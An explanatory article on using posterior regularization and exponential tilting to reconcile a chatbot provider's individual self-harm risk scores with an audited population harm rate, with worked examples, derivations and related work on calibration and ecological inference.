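# Matching a model of individual users to audited population harm rates with posterior regularization

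## The problem of one population figure and many individual predictions

Posterior regularization is a machine learning method for correcting a probability model with outside information. The information consists of averages over many cases, such as a rate or a share. Among the models that reproduce these averages, the method picks the one closest to the original. Ganchev, Graça and colleagues (2010) presented it as a general framework in *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models* and tested it on language problems such as aligning the words of a text with those of its translation. A company that runs a chatbot can face a similar problem if it has a classifier that scores every user for risk, and those scores disagree with an audited figure for how often harm occurs among all its users.

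Suppose a provider has 100,000 users (the numbers are illustrative). A model uses each user's conversations to estimate the probability that the user will self-harm in the coming month. It assigns 0.05% to 98,000 users, 4% to another 1,900, and 75% to the last 100, which gives 49 + 76 + 75 = 200 expected cases. Auditors with access to better records then find 100 cases. They report only the total, so the provider learns that its estimates are on average twice as high as they should be, but not which estimates are wrong.

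The audit rules out the original scores, but many other sets of scores agree with it. Halving every score brings the sum to 100. Giving every user the same 0.1% does too, but it discards everything that distinguished one user from another. Subtracting 0.1 percentage points from every score doesn't work, because 98,000 people would end up with a negative probability. Choosing among the sets that agree with the audit requires some further principle.

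Medical statisticians know this mismatch well. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "mean calibration" for the comparison of average predicted risk with the overall event rate, and gives an example of its failure. Two British models of ten-year heart risk rank patients about equally well. The chance that a random patient who has the event scores above a random patient who does not is 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. QRISK2 also gets the level of risk right, but Framingham overestimates it. At the traditional 20% threshold for intervention, Framingham selects 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, nearly twice the 110 that QRISK2 selects.

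When a harm is rare, it is easy to overestimate how common it is. In a footnote, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares detecting rare cases to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A test that is right 99% of the time for both groups would flag about 100 healthy people for every sick one.

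### The basic terms

An individual-level model gives each user, conversation or response its own probability of harm, such as the 4% and the 75% above. Working examples exist. The one in OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* scores text and images for categories that include self-harm, with scores calibrated to reflect how likely the content is to match the category. (It scores content. A message about self-harm and a person who will go on to self-harm are different things to predict, and an audit of one says little about the other.)

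The population rate is the share of all users, conversations or responses that involve a defined harm in a stated period. In the example, it is 100 users out of 100,000 in a month, or 0.1%. The target rate is the population rate that the individual-level model must match or stay under.

A latent label is a fact about a case that the modeller cannot observe, here whether a given user will self-harm this month. The label is 1 if the user will and 0 if not. A score of 4% is an estimate, based on the evidence available beforehand, of the probability that the label is 1.

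An expectation is an average weighted by probability. For one user with a predicted probability of 4%, the expected label is 0.04, and for 1,900 such users the expected number of cases is 76. An expectation constraint is a requirement on such an average. For example, it can require the expected number of cases to be 100 without setting the probability for any single user.

Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A 4% risk has odds of 4 to 96 and log-odds of −3.18; a 75% risk has odds of 3 to 1 and log-odds of 1.10. The scale is convenient because evidence can be taken into account by addition. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies and calculated the risk that an alarm from a hypothetical algorithm would imply in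 different populations. If the alarm is ten times as common among people who later have the outcome as among those who do not, it adds ln 10, or 2.30, to the log-odds of anyone it flags. In the general population, where 0.01% of people die by suicide in a year, a flagged person's risk is 0.1%. Among people who have left hospital after treatment for self-harm, 16% of whom self-harm again within a year, a flagged person's risk is 66%.

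Every individual score therefore includes the population rate as a starting point, to which the model adds the personal evidence. If the modeller had the wrong starting point but the right evidence, every user's log-odds are off by the same amount. This is a reason for the first repair that Van Calster and colleagues mention for regression models, which is to change the intercept, the constant term in everyone's log-odds.

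KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and it is zero when they are the same. For a yes-or-no label with original probability p and revised probability q, it equals

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Moving one user from 75% to 50% gives 0.144. Adding the divergences over all 100,000 users puts a number on how much a whole set of revisions disturbs the original model:

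| Revision | 98,000 users | 1,900 users | 100 users | Expected cases | Total KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05% | 4% | 75% | 200 | 0 |
| Same score for everyone | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 100 | 225 |
| Halve every score | 0.025% | 2% | 37.5% | 100 | 51 |
| Lower all log-odds by 0.99 | 0.019% | 1.5% | 52.7% | 100 | 44 |

All three revisions meet the target, but the common shift in log-odds disturbs the original scores least, and no other set of scores with 100 expected cases has a smaller total. Posterior regularization adds the requirement that, among all models that agree with the audit, we choose the one closest to the existing model.

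Many sets of individual predictions can match the same population figure, so someone has to choose among them. Mann and McCallum, in *Simple, Robust, Scalable Semi-supervised Learning via Expectation Regularization*, trained classifiers with a penalty for departing from the known share of each class. They found that training occasionally produced a classifier that gave every example the same probabilities. If the known shares of three classes were 50%, 35% and 15%, the classifier would match them exactly by giving each example those three probabilities, but its predictions would be useless because it would put every example in the same class. To counter this, they added a parameter that makes each prediction more peaked.

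### Coarse models of populations, detailed models of individuals

The general idea comes from *Latent Bayesian melding for integrating individual and population models* (Zhong, Goddard and Sutton, 2015), which starts from the observation that good models of populations often look very different from good models of individuals. Heights across a country roughly follow a bell curve, which two numbers describe, but a researcher modeling one person's height might prefer a detailed model with many features of that person's genotype. In social networks, a simple growth rule, in which newcomers tend to link to members who already have many links, reproduces how links are distributed over the whole network. To predict whether two particular people are linked, a website would more likely train a classifier on each person's history.

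Every model of individuals implies a population total, which is the sum of its predictions. That total can be badly wrong even when the individual predictions look fine. In the chatbot example, suppose the true risk of the 98,000 low-scoring users is 0.02% and the model predicts 0.05%. An error of 0.03 percentage points is too small to notice in one user's score, but across the group it overstates the expected number of cases by about 29. The population figure is reliable for the total but can't distinguish between users, so it makes sense to combine both kinds of information in one model.

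Moment matching is the usual way to combine a population figure with individual predictions. It adjusts the detailed model until chosen averages under it equal given values. Zhong and colleagues place posterior regularization in this family. In their case study, the task is to split a household's electricity meter reading into the consumption of single appliances. The structure of that problem carries over to a chatbot, but whether the rest does depends on what the constraint acts on.

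### Estimates, simulations and behaviour

A constraint must act on a probability distribution, and a chatbot provider has at least three to choose from: its estimates about real users, a population of simulated users it may have for testing, and the chatbot's own distribution over responses to a prompt. These are easy to confuse because the same mathematics can apply to each.

*Inferring latent attributes of Twitter users with label regularization* (Mohammady Ardehaly and Culotta, 2015) is the closest published precedent for making such estimates about real users. It infers the age, ethnicity and politics of Twitter users without labelling anyone by hand. The classifier is trained so that its average predictions for groups of users come close to known shares. For the 46,000 or so users located in Cook County, for example, the target was the Census figure of 45% White. With hundreds of such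 constraints, the classifier came within 2% of a conventionally trained one on three of four tasks. Mohammady Ardehaly and Culotta warn that Twitter users are not a representative sample of a county's residents, so some of the targets were wrong for the users they were applied to. An audited harm rate has the same weakness if the auditors studied a different group from the one the provider scores.

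Political scientists have an older version of this task, called ecological inference, in which they model how individuals voted when only the aggregate results are known. *A Probabilistic Approach for Learning with Label Proportions* (Sun, Sheldon and O'Connor, 2017) applied it to a US presidential election. Constraining the classifier to match the Census figure for Cook County, or a voting model to match election results, clearly changes only what researchers believe about individuals, not their ethnicity or votes.

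With simulated users, the constraint determines which users appear in the test, and developers usually want hard cases. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes evaluations on conversations designed to emulate high-risk situations, and in a 2025 post on sensitive conversations the company cautions that error rates from its deliberately difficult tests do not represent average traffic. Suppose half the conversations in a test are high-risk, and the chatbot responds badly in 10% of those and never in the others. The test shows a failure rate of 5%. If the simulated users are reweighted so that 0.1% of conversations are high-risk, the rate falls to 0.01%. The new rate forecasts real traffic better, but the chatbot has not changed, and a person in crisis who writes to it still faces a 10% chance of a bad response.

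Only a constraint on the deployed system's own distribution of responses changes what people read. Such a constraint labels responses, for example by whether they contain instructions for self-harm, and meeting it means generating fewer of the harmful ones. That requires further training or intervening as the system generates its response, both of which are much harder to engineer than adjusting scores.

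### Why better estimates prevent no harm by themselves

Among the 100,000 users, the provider expected 200 cases of harm before the correction and expects 100 after it. The actual number is 100 either way. The correction makes the forecast accurate, which is useful, but it doesn't make anyone safer.

The confusion becomes dangerous when the target is a goal rather than a measurement. If a regulator set a limit of 50 cases a month, the provider could lower everyone's log-odds further until the scores added up to 50, and its dashboard would show compliance. There would still be 100 cases, and the scores, which the audit had corrected on average, would now be too low by an average factor of two. The only defensible target for estimates about real users is the best available measurement of what happens, and a desired rate makes sense only as a constraint on behaviour.

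Estimates matter through the actions they trigger. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes one such process: automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that the company may notify a person the user has chosen in advance, and trained staff then review the situation. Changing the scores can change who gets reviewed, sometimes for the worse. Suppose the provider in the example sends every user with a score of 2% or more to human review. With the original scores, that covers 2,000 people. After the shift in log-odds, the middle group's score is 1.5%, so only 100 people are reviewed. The corrected model predicts 29 cases among the 1,900 who no longer are. Although the new scores are more accurate, fewer people in danger get help unless the provider also lowers the threshold.

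Recognizing risk also does not guarantee a good response. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports on research that found chatbots good at spotting distress but frequently poor at referring users to resources. OpenAI separately estimates how many users show signs of suicidal planning or intent (0.15% in a given week) and how often its model's responses fall short of what the company wants. A provider could know the first figure exactly without having made any progress on the second.

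### Two open questions

No published study seems to have used posterior regularization to hold a chatbot to a harm rate, so it is an open question whether a provider can enforce a population target on a deployed system this way. The case for doing so has to rest on related research on posterior regularization itself, the calibration of generative models, safety training under constraints, and the measurement of harm.

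Meeting the target for a population does not determine the risk of any one person in it. A harm rate of 0.1% fits a population in which every user has a one-in-a-thousand risk, but it also fits one in which one user in a thousand is certain to be harmed and the rest are safe. Statisticians also disagree about whether an individual has a risk at all, apart from the groups to which someone might assign that individual. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) surveys the possible meanings of the term. It distinguishes reasoning from group to individual, which starts from frequencies and tries to reach the single case, from reasoning in the opposite direction. A provider that applies an audited group frequency to its users' scores is reasoning from group to individual.

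## How posterior regularization works

To choose among the sets of scores that agree with an audit, posterior regularization solves an optimization problem with exactly one solution. In Bayesian statistics, a posterior is a probability distribution over something unknown, given the data. Here the unknowns are the users' latent labels, and the regularization restricts their distribution.

### The optimization problem

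Let X be everything the provider has observed about its users, and let Y be a labelling, with one latent label per user. With 100,000 users, a labelling is a string of 100,000 ones and zeros. The individual-level model gives each possible labelling a probability p(Y) based on X. If the model treats users as independent, p(Y) is the product of the probabilities of each user's label.

The audit enters through a constraint feature φ(Y), which can be any number that depends on the labelling. For a harm rate, φ(Y) is the number of ones, or in other words the number of users who come to harm. The bound b is the highest average that φ may have, such as 100 cases. The task is to find a new distribution q over labellings:

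minimize KL(q ‖ p) subject to E_q[φ(Y)] ≤ b.

E_q[φ(Y)] is the expected value of φ(Y) under q. KL(q ‖ p) is the sum of q(Y) ln(q(Y)/p(Y)) over all labellings Y. When users are independent under both distributions, the KL divergence is the sum of the individual users' divergences.

Ganchev and colleagues explain the method using the example of a program that tags each word of a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. Suppose every sentence should contain at least one verb. Since the method works with upper bounds, they define φ as minus the number of verbs and set b to −1. This constraint holds only on average, so a tagging without any verb keeps some probability. To rule out such taggings, the program would have to check at every word whether a verb occurs elsewhere in the sentence, and its fast word-by-word calculations would no longer work.

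A harm count raises the same difficulty, because requiring every labelling to contain exactly 100 ones would make each user's label depend on everyone else's. Requiring only that the expected count be 100 leaves the labels independent. The actual count can then differ from 100, with a standard deviation of about 8 in the example of 100,000 users.

### Deriving the exponential tilt

The derivation uses a Lagrange multiplier, which works like a price on exceeding the bound. Write

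L = Σ q(Y) ln(q(Y)/p(Y)) + λ (Σ q(Y) φ(Y) − b) + γ (Σ q(Y) − 1),

where each sum runs over all labellings. The first term is the KL divergence. In the second term, λ is the price per case above the bound, and it can't be negative. The third term, with its own multiplier γ, makes the probabilities add up to 1. At the minimum, the derivative of L with respect to each q(Y) is zero:

ln q(Y) + 1 − ln p(Y) + λφ(Y) + γ = 0.

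So q(Y) is p(Y) times exp(−λφ(Y)) times a constant. The constant must make the total equal 1, which gives

q*(Y) = p(Y) exp(−λφ(Y)) / Z(λ), where Z(λ) = Σ p(Y) exp(−λφ(Y)).

The exponential tilt multiplies a labelling's probability by e^−λ for each case of harm in it. If λ is 0.99, the factor is 0.37, so probability shifts from labellings with many cases to labellings with few. Dividing by the normalizer, Z(λ), makes the probabilities sum to 1 again.

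Only λ is still unknown. Substituting q* into L cancels the terms that contain the average of φ, and what remains depends on λ alone:

D(λ) = −bλ − ln Z(λ).

Maximizing D over λ ≥ 0 is called the dual problem. The slope of D is E_q[φ(Y)] − b, the amount by which the tilted model's average of φ exceeds the bound. While the slope is positive, λ is too small. At the maximum the slope is zero, so the average equals the bound. The exception is when the original model already meets the constraint with room to spare. The slope is then negative at λ = 0, so the best λ is zero and q* is the same as p. The second derivative of D is minus the variance of φ under the tilted model, so it is never positive, and any local maximum of D is also a global maximum.

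The solution has the same form with several constraints, except that b and λ become lists with one entry per constraint, and λφ becomes the sum of each multiplier times its feature.

### One unknown per constraint

The original problem has one unknown for every possible labelling of the users. With 100,000 users, that is 2^100,000 unknowns, a number with more than 30,000 digits. The dual has one unknown per constraint, so matching a single harm rate requires finding only one number, however many users the provider has.

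The normalizer Z(λ) still looks like a sum over all labellings, but it simplifies. The count is a sum over users and p is a product over users, so

ln Z(λ) = Σ ln(1 − p_i + p_i e^−λ),

where p_i is the model's probability for user i and the sum has one term per user. The tilted distribution is also a product over users, and user i's new probability is

q_i = p_i e^−λ / (1 − p_i + p_i e^−λ).

This formula lowers everyone's log-odds by λ. Ganchev and colleagues prove more generally that if φ is a sum over the model's factors, then q* factors in the same way as the model. A developer can therefore run the tilted model with the same algorithms as the original.

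For a single harm rate, the whole procedure is short:

1. Predict. Run the individual-level model to get p_i for every user. Set λ to zero, so that q_i equals p_i.
2. Compute the average. Add up the q_i and compare the sum with b. (Dividing both by the number of users turns counts into rates.)
3. Adjust λ. Raise it if the sum is too high and lower it if the sum is too low. If b is a cap, stop at zero.
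4. Tilt. Recompute every q_i from the original p_i and the new λ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the sum is close enough to b.

In the example from the previous section, λ = 0 gives 200 expected cases, λ = 0.5 gives 141 and λ = 1 gives 99, so the required λ is just below 1. Repeatedly halving the interval finds it in a few rounds. With many constraints, Ganchev and colleagues use projected gradient ascent, which changes each multiplier in proportion to how far its constraint is from being met, then resets any negative multiplier to zero. Tilting user scores takes little compute because the model only has to run once. For models of whole sentences, each round requires a new pass through the model, which Ganchev and colleagues call the main bottleneck.

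### Retraining on the tilted labels

The procedure so far corrects the scores once and leaves the model that produced them unchanged. Ganchev and colleagues mainly use the tilt inside a training loop adapted from an older algorithm called expectation maximization (EM).

EM trains models with unobserved labels by alternating between two steps. In the E-step, the current model assigns probabilities to the missing labels. In the M-step, the algorithm refits the model's parameters, written θ, as if those probabilities were observed, fractional labels. Ganchev and colleagues change only the E-step, where they tilt the computed probabilities to satisfy the constraints. The M-step then trains the model on the tilted labels, and the loop repeats with the updated model.

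The loop maximizes

J(θ) = L(θ) − min KL(q ‖ p_θ),

where L(θ) is now the log-likelihood, a measure of how well the model explains the observed data, and the minimum is over all q that satisfy the constraints. Both steps increase the same quantity, L(θ) − KL(q ‖ p_θ). The first does so by choosing q with θ fixed, and the second by choosing θ with q fixed. J can therefore never fall from one round to the next, although the loop can get stuck at a local maximum.

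Simple word-alignment models tend to match a rare word with four or five words of the other language. In one experiment, Ganchev and colleagues required each word to have at most one partner on average. No parameter in the model represents this rule, but retraining still changed the model's translation table. The table's average entropy, a measure of uncertainty, was 0.6 bits, compared with 2.0 to 2.6 bits after ordinary EM.

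They also compared training under a constraint with applying it only at prediction time, using 100,000 English and French sentences. For the one-partner rule, correcting an ordinary model at prediction time did worse than training with the rule. A second constraint, which required the English-to-French and French-to-English alignments to agree, helped more at prediction time. Applying a constraint at prediction time always improved the model, so a developer who can apply it both in training and at prediction time probably should.

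For a single harm rate, though, retraining may add nothing. Suppose the scorer is a logistic regression, which computes a user's log-odds as a weighted sum of evidence plus an intercept. The tilt subtracts λ from everyone's log-odds. If the tilted labels are the only training data, the M-step can reproduce them exactly by lowering the intercept by λ, and the second round changes nothing. Retraining matters when the training data also include labelled cases, or when the constraints concern patterns for which the model has no separate parameter.

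A single rate is also too little to train a scorer from scratch. Ganchev and colleagues note that when a model only predicts labels, and there are no labelled cases and no prior preference among parameters, every model that satisfies the constraints maximizes the objective. That includes a model that gives every user the same score.

The two approaches also differ for new users. A one-off correction applies only to the users whose scores went into the sum. A retrained model extends the correction to new users, but their average isn't guaranteed to be right. Ganchev and colleagues say it is typically fairly close if the model is flexible enough. Both approaches change only the scorer, not the chatbot.

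### Exact targets, caps and soft constraints

An audit can show that scores are too low as well as too high, so the measured rate should be an exact target rather than a cap. The only change to the mathematics is that λ can be negative, in which case the tilt raises everyone's score. Ganchev and colleagues point out that two inequalities, an upper and a lower bound, have the same effect but require a second multiplier.

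*Alternating Projections for Learning with Expectation Constraints* (Bellare, Druck and McCallum, 2012) gives examples of several kinds of constraint. One is a cap, such as that a citation should contain the journal's name at most once. Another is a range, such as that between 70% and 90% of documents that mention "firewire" might be about Macs. A third is a soft target, such as that about 95% of documents that mention "windows" might be about IBM computers.

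Soft constraints are useful when the modeller doesn't fully trust the number. They come in several forms, and each has a simple effect on the multiplier:

- An allowance lets the average miss the target by up to a fixed amount ε. For a single cap, this is the same as replacing b with b + ε.
- A linear penalty charges σ for each unit of the miss. The dual stays the same except that λ can't exceed σ. With σ = 0.5, the correction in the running example would stop at 141 expected cases.
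- A squared penalty adds the square of the miss, divided by 2β. At the solution, the miss equals β times the size of the multiplier, so a target that conflicts strongly with the model also ends up further from being met.

Ganchev and colleagues show that the first two are equivalent in the sense that for every ε, some σ gives the same model. The audit does not supply any of these settings. To make the softness reflect the audit's uncertainty, a provider needs an additional model of that uncertainty, such as the Bayesian melding of Zhong and colleagues.

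A hard constraint may also be impossible to satisfy. If every user's score is strictly between 0 and 100%, a single rate in that range can always be matched, but several rates can contradict one another. For example, one audit might put the overall rate at 0.1% while another puts it at 0.2% for each half of the users. Scores of exactly zero can also make a constraint impossible to satisfy, because the tilt multiplies probabilities and so leaves a zero unchanged. If a model gives a zero to all but 50 users, no multiplier will bring the expected number of cases to 100.

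When no distribution can meet the target, λ grows without limit. *Bayesian Inference with Posterior Regularization and applications to Infinite Latent SVMs* (Zhu, Chen and Xing, 2012) mentions a practical way to check for this, which is to solve the dual and see whether it diverges. A target of exactly zero harm is an exception, because it also sends λ to infinity even though a distribution that meets it exists. With a penalty instead of a hard constraint, contradictory targets still produce an answer that compromises between them.

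### Generalized expectation criteria, and a comparison

*Generalized Expectation Criteria for Semi-Supervised Learning with Weakly Labeled Data* (Mann and McCallum, 2010) describes the method most similar to posterior regularization. It extends their earlier penalty on class shares to other averages. The optimizer changes the model's parameters directly, without a separate distribution q, to bring the model's own average closer to the target. It must therefore calculate how every parameter affects every constrained average, which takes much longer than the tilt for models that label sequences.

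Mann and McCallum also tested what happens if the target is wrong. In a task that involved finding names in text, the most common class made up 84% of cases. When they set the target for that class to 61%, accuracy fell only slightly. Accuracy depends on which class gets the highest probability, and that can stay the same when the probabilities shift. An error in the target does more damage to a forecast of how many users will come to harm, because a hard constraint reproduces that error in the forecast.

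Bellare and colleagues compared the two approaches in work first presented in 2009. Their method alternates between tilting and refitting and has the same objective as posterior regularization with soft constraints. Their constraints covered whole datasets, as a constraint on a harm rate does. They note that earlier applications of posterior regularization had mostly constrained single sentences.

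The first task was to classify documents without any labelled examples, using only a list of words and the classes they tend to indicate. In a collection about sports, for example, "puck" indicates hockey. Each constraint applied to the average prediction over all documents that contain the word. The words came from two methods: information gain, which measures how much a word helps predict the class, and LDA, a model that finds topics in text. The baseline was a model that could use only the listed words as evidence, trained with generalized expectation criteria. The table gives macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results over classes, with 1 being a perfect score.

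| Documents | Word selection | Alternating projections | Generalized expectation | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 newsgroups | Information gain | 0.680 | 0.704 | 0.643 |
| 20 newsgroups | LDA | 0.643 | 0.667 | 0.585 |
| Movie | Information gain | 0.800 | 0.797 | 0.772 |
| Movie | LDA | 0.621 | 0.623 | 0.607 |
| Sector | Information gain | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.719 |
| Sector | LDA | 0.625 | 0.596 | 0.544 |
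| SRAA | Information gain | 0.713 | 0.651 | 0.585 |
| SRAA | LDA | 0.589 | 0.559 | 0.520 |
| WebKB | Information gain | 0.772 | 0.774 | 0.745 |
| WebKB | LDA | 0.588 | 0.615 | 0.593 |

Alternating projections did significantly better in three of the ten comparisons, and generalized expectation did in two. Both beat the baseline in almost every case, which means the models had learned to use words nobody had specified. A document containing "puck" also contains other words, and refitting on the tilted labels gives those words weight too.

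The second task was to divide apartment ads into fields such as rent, size and neighborhood, again without labelled examples. Bellare and colleagues used 200 ads and 11 types of field. With constraints on single words, their method labelled 61.2% of words correctly. Accuracy rose to 68.1% when they added a constraint that 90% of neighboring pairs of words across the whole dataset should belong to the same field. Generalized expectation had reached 66.6% in an earlier study without this extra constraint, so it was the more accurate method when both had the same information. Bellare and colleagues considered adding the constraint to generalized expectation, but its running time would then have grown with the fourth power of the number of labels, compared with the square for their own method.

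The 90% constraint is the closest thing in this experiment to a harm rate, since it is a single share over a whole dataset. It improved individual predictions by seven percentage points because it encoded the fact that fields come in blocks. A harm rate contains no such structural information, so a provider shouldn't expect a similar gain in telling users apart.

### The wider family

The basic idea dates to 1957, when the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the most uncertain of all distributions that have the required averages. This is also the one closest, in KL divergence, to a distribution that treats all outcomes as equally likely. Posterior regularization uses a trained model in place of that uniform distribution. *Toward a 'Standard Model' of Machine Learning* (Hu and Xing, 2023) describes both as cases of one general scheme, in which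 a "teacher" distribution combines the current model with outside information and a "student" model learns from it. When the outside information is a reward, the tilt appears in methods for fine-tuning language models.

*Learning From Measurements in Exponential Families* (Liang, Jordan and Klein, 2009) treats the population figure as noisy evidence. A measurement is the true total of some feature over all cases, plus an error. The label of one example and the share of positive labels in a dataset are both measurements, so a single Bayesian model can use both. The exact calculation is intractable because a measurement of the total makes all the labels depend on one another. Liang and colleagues therefore replace the true total with the expected total, and Ganchev and colleagues show that this approximation, together with a standard simplification of the posterior, yields posterior regularization.

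Liang and colleagues tested this on apartment ads as well. With 10 labelled ads, accuracy was 67.7%, and it rose to 71.4% when they added the frequency of the most common label for each of 33 words. With 100 labelled ads, the same addition raised it from 81.5% to 82.5%. Aggregate figures were worth more when individual labels were scarce. (The comparison flatters them a little, since the frequencies came from all 100 labelled ads even when the model could see only 10.)

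Zhu and colleagues' regularized Bayesian inference applies the constraint to a distribution over models. Bayesian inference normally weights each model by how well it explains the data and how plausible it was beforehand. Their method adjusts those weights to account for the constraint. A provider that used it would have many candidate scorers with different weights, and the constraint would apply to the weighted average of their predictions. The solution is again the original distribution times an exponential, with one multiplier per constraint. Zhu and colleagues warn that the added flexibility has risks, for example that the result might not settle on the right answer as data accumulate.

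Economists reached the exponential tilt by a different route. Their theories often imply that certain averages, called moments, are zero at the true parameter values. The generalized method of moments chooses the parameters that bring these averages as close to zero as possible in the sample. Stutzer and Kitamura (1997), in *An Information-Theoretic Alternative to Generalized Method of Moments Estimation*, observe that this method performs poorly in some small samples. They propose an alternative, exponential tilting, that is equally accurate in large samples. It reweights the observations so that the averages are exactly zero, while keeping the weights as close to equal as possible, as measured by KL divergence.

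Imbens, Johnson and Spady (1998), in *Information Theoretic Approaches to Inference in Moment Condition Models*, use the multipliers, one for each moment, to test the theory. If the theory is right, the data should need little tilting. They report that such tests are "often startlingly more effective than their conventional counterparts." A chatbot provider could similarly use λ to measure how strongly the audit contradicts the scorer.

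Exponential tilting, the econometric method, changes the weight of each observed case, whereas posterior regularization changes the probabilities assigned to the cases' hidden labels. A provider using exponential tilting would reweight simulated users until the test population resembles real traffic.

Domke (2020), in *Moment-Matching Conditions for Exponential Families with Conditioning or Hidden Data*, uses "generalized moment matching" for a property of maximum likelihood training. It is not the name of any one of these methods. In an exponential family, where the logarithm of a probability is a weighted sum of features plus a normalizing term, the best-fitting model has the same average features as the data. Domke extends this to models that predict labels from given inputs and to data with hidden parts. When parts are hidden, the data average is weighted by the model's probabilities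 for the missing values.

In a looser sense, the phrase covers any moment matching, including posterior regularization with an exact target. With a cap, posterior regularization matches the average to the cap only if the original model's average exceeded it, and with a soft constraint it only comes close. The training loop does two kinds of matching at once, as Liang and colleagues point out for their version. The tilted labels match the outside figure, and the retrained model matches the tilted labels on the average of each of the model's features.

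## What a single rate does to each user's score

Matching scores to one audited harm rate multiplies every user's odds of harm by the same factor. This raises or lowers all the scores but keeps users in the same order.

### Why the ranking stays the same

The exponential tilt lowers everyone's log-odds by λ, so it multiplies everyone's odds by e^−λ. If user i's probability of harm is p_i before the correction and q_i after it, then

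q_i / (1 − q_i) = e^−λ × p_i / (1 − p_i).

The factor e^−λ is the same positive number for everyone. Odds rise with probability, so if p_i is greater than p_j, then q_i is greater than q_j, and users with equal scores stay level. The proof needs a yes-or-no label and a single rate. (With a separate rate for each of several subgroups, each subgroup gets its own factor, and users in different subgroups can change places.)

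A provider with enough staff to review 50 users would therefore pick the same 50 before and after the correction. The correction also doesn't change the chance that a random user who comes to harm has a higher score than a random user who doesn't.

### An example with 1,000 users

Suppose a scorer gives 900 users a probability of 0.001, 90 users 0.02, and 10 users 0.30. The scores add up to 5.7 expected cases, but an audit of the same users finds 3 cases. Multiplying every user's odds by about 0.478 brings the sum down to 3.0, so λ is about 0.738. For a user in the top group, the odds fall from 0.429 to 0.205, which lowers the probability from 0.30 to 0.170.

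| Users | Original score | Expected cases | Corrected score | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.00048 | 0.43 |
| 90 | 0.02 | 1.8 | 0.0097 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 0.170 | 1.70 |
| All 1,000 | | 5.7 | | 3.0 |

The lowest scores fall by the largest percentage, 52%, compared with 43% for the top scores. The top scores still fall most in absolute terms. The ten top users are 1% of the population but account for almost half of the 2.7 expected cases that the correction removes.

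Even if every corrected score were right, the number of cases would vary with a standard deviation of about 1.6, and the chance of exactly three cases would be only 24%. Since the auditors counted exactly three, the provider could instead use Bayes' theorem to condition on that count. Each top user's probability would then be 17.4% instead of 17.0%, so the choice makes little difference in this example.

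### What the rate leaves open

The audit gives the number of cases but not which users they were. All three could be among the top ten users, or all three could be among the lowest 900:

| Users | Corrected score | Actual rate if the top ten include all three cases | Actual rate if the lowest 900 include all three cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.05% | 0 | 0.33% |
| 90 | 0.97% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 17.0% | 30% | 0 |

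If all three cases are in the top ten, their original score of 0.30 was right and the correction makes it too low. The error was in the scores of the other 990 users, which predicted another 2.7 cases when there were none. If all three cases are among the lowest 900, their original score was already too low by a factor of three, and the correction makes it too low by a factor of seven.

The original scores make it 78 times as likely that the three cases are all in the top ten as that they are all in the lowest 900. The correction multiplies the probability of every labelling with three cases by the same number, so the ratio stays at 78 and the audit adds nothing to the scorer's evidence about who is at risk.

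The same property makes it hard to judge the correction by its results. The log score, a common measure of probability forecasts, adds up the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to each user's actual outcome. With three actual cases, the correction raises the log score by 0.90, whichever three users they are. If all three are in the top ten, those ten users' part of the score falls by 0.51, while the other 990 users' part rises by 1.41. The gain equals the KL divergence between the corrected and original models, so it can't be negative as long as the audited count is right. A provider that sees its log score rise after such a correction learns that its original total was wrong, but doesn't learn whether it can now identify people in danger.

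### Ecological inference

The same problem arises in ecological inference, where Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) is the classic warning. The 1930 US census counted 97.3 million people aged ten and over, of whom 13.2 million were foreign-born and 3.9 million were illiterate. These totals alone would allow any number of illiterate immigrants from zero to 3.9 million. The census also recorded the actual number, 1.3 million. About 10% of immigrants were illiterate, compared with 3% of people born in the country, and the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy among individuals was 0.118. But across the 48 states, the correlation between the percentage of immigrants and the percentage of illiterate people was −0.526. Someone with only the state figures might have concluded that immigrants were more literate than people born in the country.

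The structure is easy to write down. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, start from what they call the accounting identity, which says that an overall average is the average of the group averages, weighted by group size. For the 1,000 users it reads

0.003 = 0.9 × (rate in the lowest group) + 0.09 × (rate in the middle group) + 0.01 × (rate in the top group).

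This is one equation with three unknowns. Since no rate can be negative, the equation limits how high each rate can be. Duncan and Davis first noted limits of this kind in 1953. The top group's rate must be between 0 and 30%, the middle group's between 0 and 3.3%, and the lowest group's between 0 and 0.33%. The corrected scores automatically fall inside these limits, but so do many other possible scores.

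To get a single answer, researchers have to add an assumption. Gary King's 1997 book *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem* treats each district's group rates, such as the shares of Black and of white voters who support a candidate, as draws from one bell-shaped distribution cut off at 0 and 1. This yields an estimate within the limits for every district. Kuriwaki and McCartan show that, like simple regression, the model also assumes that a group's behavior is unrelated to the makeup of the district. They use the 1968 presidential election in North Carolina to show how this assumption can mislead. The segregationist George Wallace did best in counties with many Black residents because white voters there were more likely to support him than white voters elsewhere. A naive analysis would suggest that Black voters preferred him. In a survey of the former Confederate states, only 0.3%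 of Black respondents who reported voting had chosen Wallace.

Posterior regularization gets its single answer from the scorer, so the result is only as credible as the scores. King's estimates for individual districts have a similar weakness because they are sensitive to the distribution the researcher assumes.

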